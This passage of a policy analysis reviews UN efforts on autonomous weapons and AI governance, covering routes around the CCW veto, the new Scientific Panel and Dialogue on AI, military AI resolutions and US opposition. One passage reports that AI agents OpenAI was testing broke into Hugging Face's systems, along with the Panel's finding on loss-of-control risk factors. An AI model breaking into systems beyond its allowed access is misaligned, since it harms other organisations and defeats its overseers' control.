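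Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had asked for more a few days earlier, calling for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control. His criteria are close to the ICRC's and avoid the ambiguity in Guterres's sentence.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor is not obliged to continue the campaign, but one of the ways around the veto would require the next Secretary-General to act.

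### Ways around the veto

That route is Article 8 of the CCW, which Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended using if the Review Conference failed. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General, as the treaty's official custodian, then asks all parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agrees, currently at least 65 of the 128 parties, the conference takes place and every state may attend, including those outside the CCW.

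Sponsors would need 65 parties to agree explicitly to a conference, and 66 had accepted the Geneva text as a basis for negotiations. But a government willing to negotiate may still not want to override Russia and the United States. The campaign's paper also does not mention that, under Article 8, states must adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would surely argue that a protocol needs consensus too. A majority could therefore force a conference to meet but might not be able to adopt a protocol there.

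An Assembly mandate avoids this problem, because the Assembly can set rules that let a conference decide by vote. A mandate would probably pass. Even if only the 98 states that backed a treaty in Geneva in November voted in favour, it would take 50 votes against to deny the resolution a two-thirds majority. No more than six states have opposed any of the texts so far, though a mandate would attract more opposition. The mandate to negotiate the nuclear ban passed by 113 votes to 35.

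The remaining possibility is for willing governments to negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. Much of the diplomatic groundwork has been done. More than 1,000 representatives from 144 countries attended a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, after regional meetings in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. But no government is prepared to lead, as Canada did on landmines and Norway did on cluster munitions. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who expects supporters to decide on such a move only after seeing what the Geneva talks produce in 2027 and 2028.

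| Treaty banning | Route | Launch or mandate | Text adopted | Time | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Outside the UN, led by Canada | October 1996 | September 1997 | 11 months | March 1999 |
| Cluster munitions | Outside the UN, led by Norway | February 2007 | May 2008 | 15 months | August 2010 |
| Nuclear weapons | Assembly mandate | December 2016 | July 2017 | Under 7 months | January 2021 |

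Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 each acted within months of a CCW Review Conference that had disappointed them. A process that began in early 2027 and moved at the same speed would have a text by mid-2028, before the Geneva group's deadline. It might well take longer, because the three earlier treaties ban whole categories of weapon, while a two-tier treaty must also regulate the weapons it allows, using terms such as "human control" that even its supporters disagree about.

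### Whether a treaty without the major powers would matter

The usual objection is that such a treaty would bind mainly the states that do not build these weapons. This happened with the treaty banning nuclear weapons. It had 74 parties in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The United States and Russia have voted against even non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons, so they would almost certainly stay out of a treaty on them.

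Supporters reply that a treaty also influences states that haven't joined, by making a weapon disreputable. The landmine treaty is their best example. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, member states destroyed tens of millions of the mines, and for years the United States restricted its own use.

That norm has weakened under the threat of war. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have left the treaty. All but Finland had also abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. The countries most worried about invasion thus seem the least willing to give up a weapon their likely enemy keeps.

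Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than mines. Many armies could give up mines because they seemed marginal, but US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Deen, called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Mines are also easy to recognise, while whether a drone attack was lawful may depend on the software or on whether an operator confirmed the target, neither of which is visible from the wreckage.

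A treaty without the major powers would therefore be unlikely to change what Russia or the United States deploys in the next few years. It could more realistically limit what its members build, buy and export, and settle a standard for their operations with allies. These gains would be modest, but greater than those from a non-binding text from Geneva in 2028.

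## What became of the recommendations on AI

Guterres's requests on AI were looser than his request on weapons, so governments could act on them more easily. Governments moved fastest on his most ambitious idea, a possible new global body, but what they created differs a lot from what he suggested.

### From a global body to a panel and a forum

On 18 July 2023, two days before he presented the brief, Guterres told the Security Council's first debate on AI that he welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity. He named the same three models as in the brief: the atomic energy agency (IAEA), the civil aviation organisation (ICAO) and the climate panel (IPCC). He also announced that he would appoint experts to study the options.

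The High-level Advisory Body on AI had 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024, and its recommendations included a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The members did not propose an agency, but they wrote that an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

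World leaders agreed to the panel and the dialogue a few days later in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote.

Guterres wanted a body that would reduce the risks of AI to peace and security, but the resolution that founded the Panel and the Dialogue, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain". Diplomats made this limit stricter as they revised the text. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), only recalled that the Compact's commitments were non-military. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the final version extends it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". This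 probably helped the resolution pass without a vote, since no government had to fear questions about its armed forces.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, describes a "clear separation" at the UN between military and civilian AI. But the same technology can serve both purposes. The Secretary-General's brief refers to "dual-use applications", and a model that finds security flaws for a software company can also find them for an army.

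### What the new bodies may do

The Panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The experts review existing research and publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus shorter briefs when they see a need.

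The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and other participants for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. In 2027 they will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, to inform a review of the Compact. The Assembly may decide at that review whether to keep the two bodies.

| Body | Main powers | What states must do | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
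| IAEA | Inspects nuclear material; can report violations to the Security Council | Admit inspectors, under safeguards agreements | Checks that civilian material does not go into weapons |
| ICAO | Adopts aviation standards; audits states | Follow the standards or report differences | Excluded |
| IPCC | Assesses climate research | Nothing | Not its subject |
| AI Panel | Assesses AI research | Nothing | Excluded |
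| AI Dialogue | Hosts discussions | Nothing | Excluded |

The new bodies have none of the powers that make the IAEA and ICAO effective. They cannot inspect a data centre, set a safety standard or require a company to hand over information. The exclusion of military matters rules out anything like the IAEA's main task of monitoring the boundary between civilian and military use. But it does not explain the bodies' lack of powers, because ICAO also deals only with civil aircraft and still sets rules that airlines everywhere follow.

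The Panel most resembles the IPCC, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes some differences. Its author, Tony Oweke, negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Governments review the IPCC's drafts and approve its summaries, and a full cycle takes six to seven years, whereas the Panel reports every year and needs nobody's approval. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some guiding role, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence.

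This independence has drawbacks, because long reviews catch mistakes and a government cannot easily disown a finding it has approved. Oweke also doubts that the Panel can stay independent of the industry it studies, because four of its members work mainly for big American technology companies. The cap on members from any one employer does not prevent this, since they can come from different companies.

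### The first findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, human rights and security, and its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate well but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, went further, saying that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

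El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. As it opened, Guterres warned that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*). The founding resolution gives the Dialogue no power to adopt rules, so any agreement reached in Geneva would not have been binding.

The Panel's next publication was closer to the brief's original concern. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September the Panel released its own brief on the incident, summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel found that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment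 that allowed it. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. Two days later Bengio addressed the Security Council, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

The Panel's civilian mandate therefore still allows some work on security. The Panel can study how a commercial system might endanger other countries, which is part of what Guterres had in mind. The software that armies use to choose targets is outside its mandate, and it can only describe the risks it finds.

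Guterres evidently thinks the gap remains. Speaking to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, he praised both bodies but called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, "backed by credible and independent oversight", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He also wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify their risks. These functions are more like those of ICAO and the IAEA than the IPCC's. The first danger he listed was AI on the battlefield, which neither of the bodies he praised is allowed to discuss.

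### Norms for military AI

In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate track on military AI in the General Assembly. Guterres had asked for "norms, rules and principles", but the track has so far produced mainly procedural results.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 | Guterres collects governments' views |
| June 2025 | Secretary-General's report | He recommends a dedicated process |
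| December 2025 | Resolution 80/58: 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | Three days of informal exchanges |
| June 2026 | Exchanges in Geneva | No consensus on measures |

The first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), affirms one principle, that international law applies throughout the "life cycle" of military AI, from design and testing to use. Having this in writing is useful, but it restates existing obligations and does not specify what they require of a programmer or a commander.

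Only 31 states sent their views for the 2025 report, compared with 73 for the report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less developed positions on military AI than on autonomous weapons, or less capacity to address it. The states that replied expected AI to make operations faster and more precise, but feared that it would leave less time for decisions about targets and cause wars to escalate by mistake. They named 11 priorities for further talks, including agreement on definitions.

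In his 2025 conclusions, Guterres urged states to take "concrete steps" towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. In 2023 he had asked for the rules that such a process would develop, so he was now asking for only the first stage of his earlier recommendation. He scaled back his request for a weapons treaty in a similar way.

The Assembly responded by holding informal exchanges on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. Experts described systems already in use, including Maven, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. The United States did not attend. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. Russia adamantly opposed anything binding, and most participants could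 agree only that more consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to prepare ideas for the Assembly's autumn session.

The five votes against the 2025 resolution came from Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. A second resolution that day met wider opposition, passing by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. It "demanded" that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Four countries with nuclear weapons, Britain, France, Russia and the United States, voted no. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The four may have objected instead to other parts of the text, or to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals.

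Some governments have written norms outside the UN. In 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and the Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits on the same subject. A declaration in Paris in February 2025 dealt with human control over weapons that use AI. These texts are voluntary, but they are closer to the "norms, rules and principles" of the brief than anything from the Assembly. Some contributors to the 2025 report worried that initiatives outside the UN would fragment the effort and undermine talks that include every country. The concern is fair, but small groups can also try out rules that 193 states would take years to agree on.

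### Counter-terrorism and national strategies

Progress on Guterres's other two requests is harder to measure. One was for a global framework to regulate and oversee the use of AI and other data-driven technology against terrorism. The concern is how governments themselves use these tools. Since 2017 the Security Council has obliged states to build watch lists, collect airline passenger data and develop systems for biometric data such as fingerprints and facial images. It told them to respect human rights but left them to work out the safeguards. With AI, governments can use this data to match faces or flag suspicious travellers in numbers that no human staff could review.

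A framework would be of little use unless it covered the security services, which lawmakers have tended to exempt from general rules on AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is open to countries outside Europe, does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. The European Union's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

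Many governments already had national AI strategies when Guterres asked for them. Canada published the first in 2017, and dozens of countries followed. But he wanted strategies consistent with humanitarian law, which matters mainly in war, and military plans are often separate. Britain, for example, issued a national AI strategy in 2021 and a defence AI strategy in 2022. Counting national strategies would therefore reveal little about whether states did what he asked. A better test would be whether a government has published rules for its armed forces and says how it enforces them. States seem to regard this work as unfinished, since "promoting national regulation" was among the 11 priorities in the 2025 report.

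### The American objection and the replies

The United States let the Panel's founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025 but forced a vote on its membership six months later. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the Assembly appointed the 40 experts on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to a Russian member who, it said, helped run a leading state-owned bank.

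The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on its "core missions", such as peace and security, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause it.

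This is a weak case against the Panel, because a body that may not prescribe anything can hardly regulate or stifle. It applies better to the common baselines and independent oversight that Guterres now wants, which could delay new systems and would give outsiders a say over American companies. The appeal to core missions is also hard to reconcile with American conduct. Two months before the appointment vote, the United States had opposed the resolution on military AI, a matter of peace and security, and it then stayed away from the talks in Geneva. It seems to have consistently held that the UN should not govern AI of any kind.

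Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, replied that AI creates interdependence that requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, stressed fairness, saying that most countries do not build advanced AI but will live with its effects and want a part in shaping the rules. France urged the Security Council in September to develop rules within the UN, and China called for shared global governance. The attack on Hugging Face supports Spain's argument, since an accident in one company's tests can damage systems elsewhere.

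Russia told the Council that each state should decide for itself on controls and that international dialogue must proceed by consensus. Yet in late November it brought a resolution on the UN's role in civilian AI to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the resolution and that it does not cover military use.

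The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The opponents included EU members, Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway. Most of them want the UN to have a role, but Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence the coming review of digital policy before talks had begun. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027.
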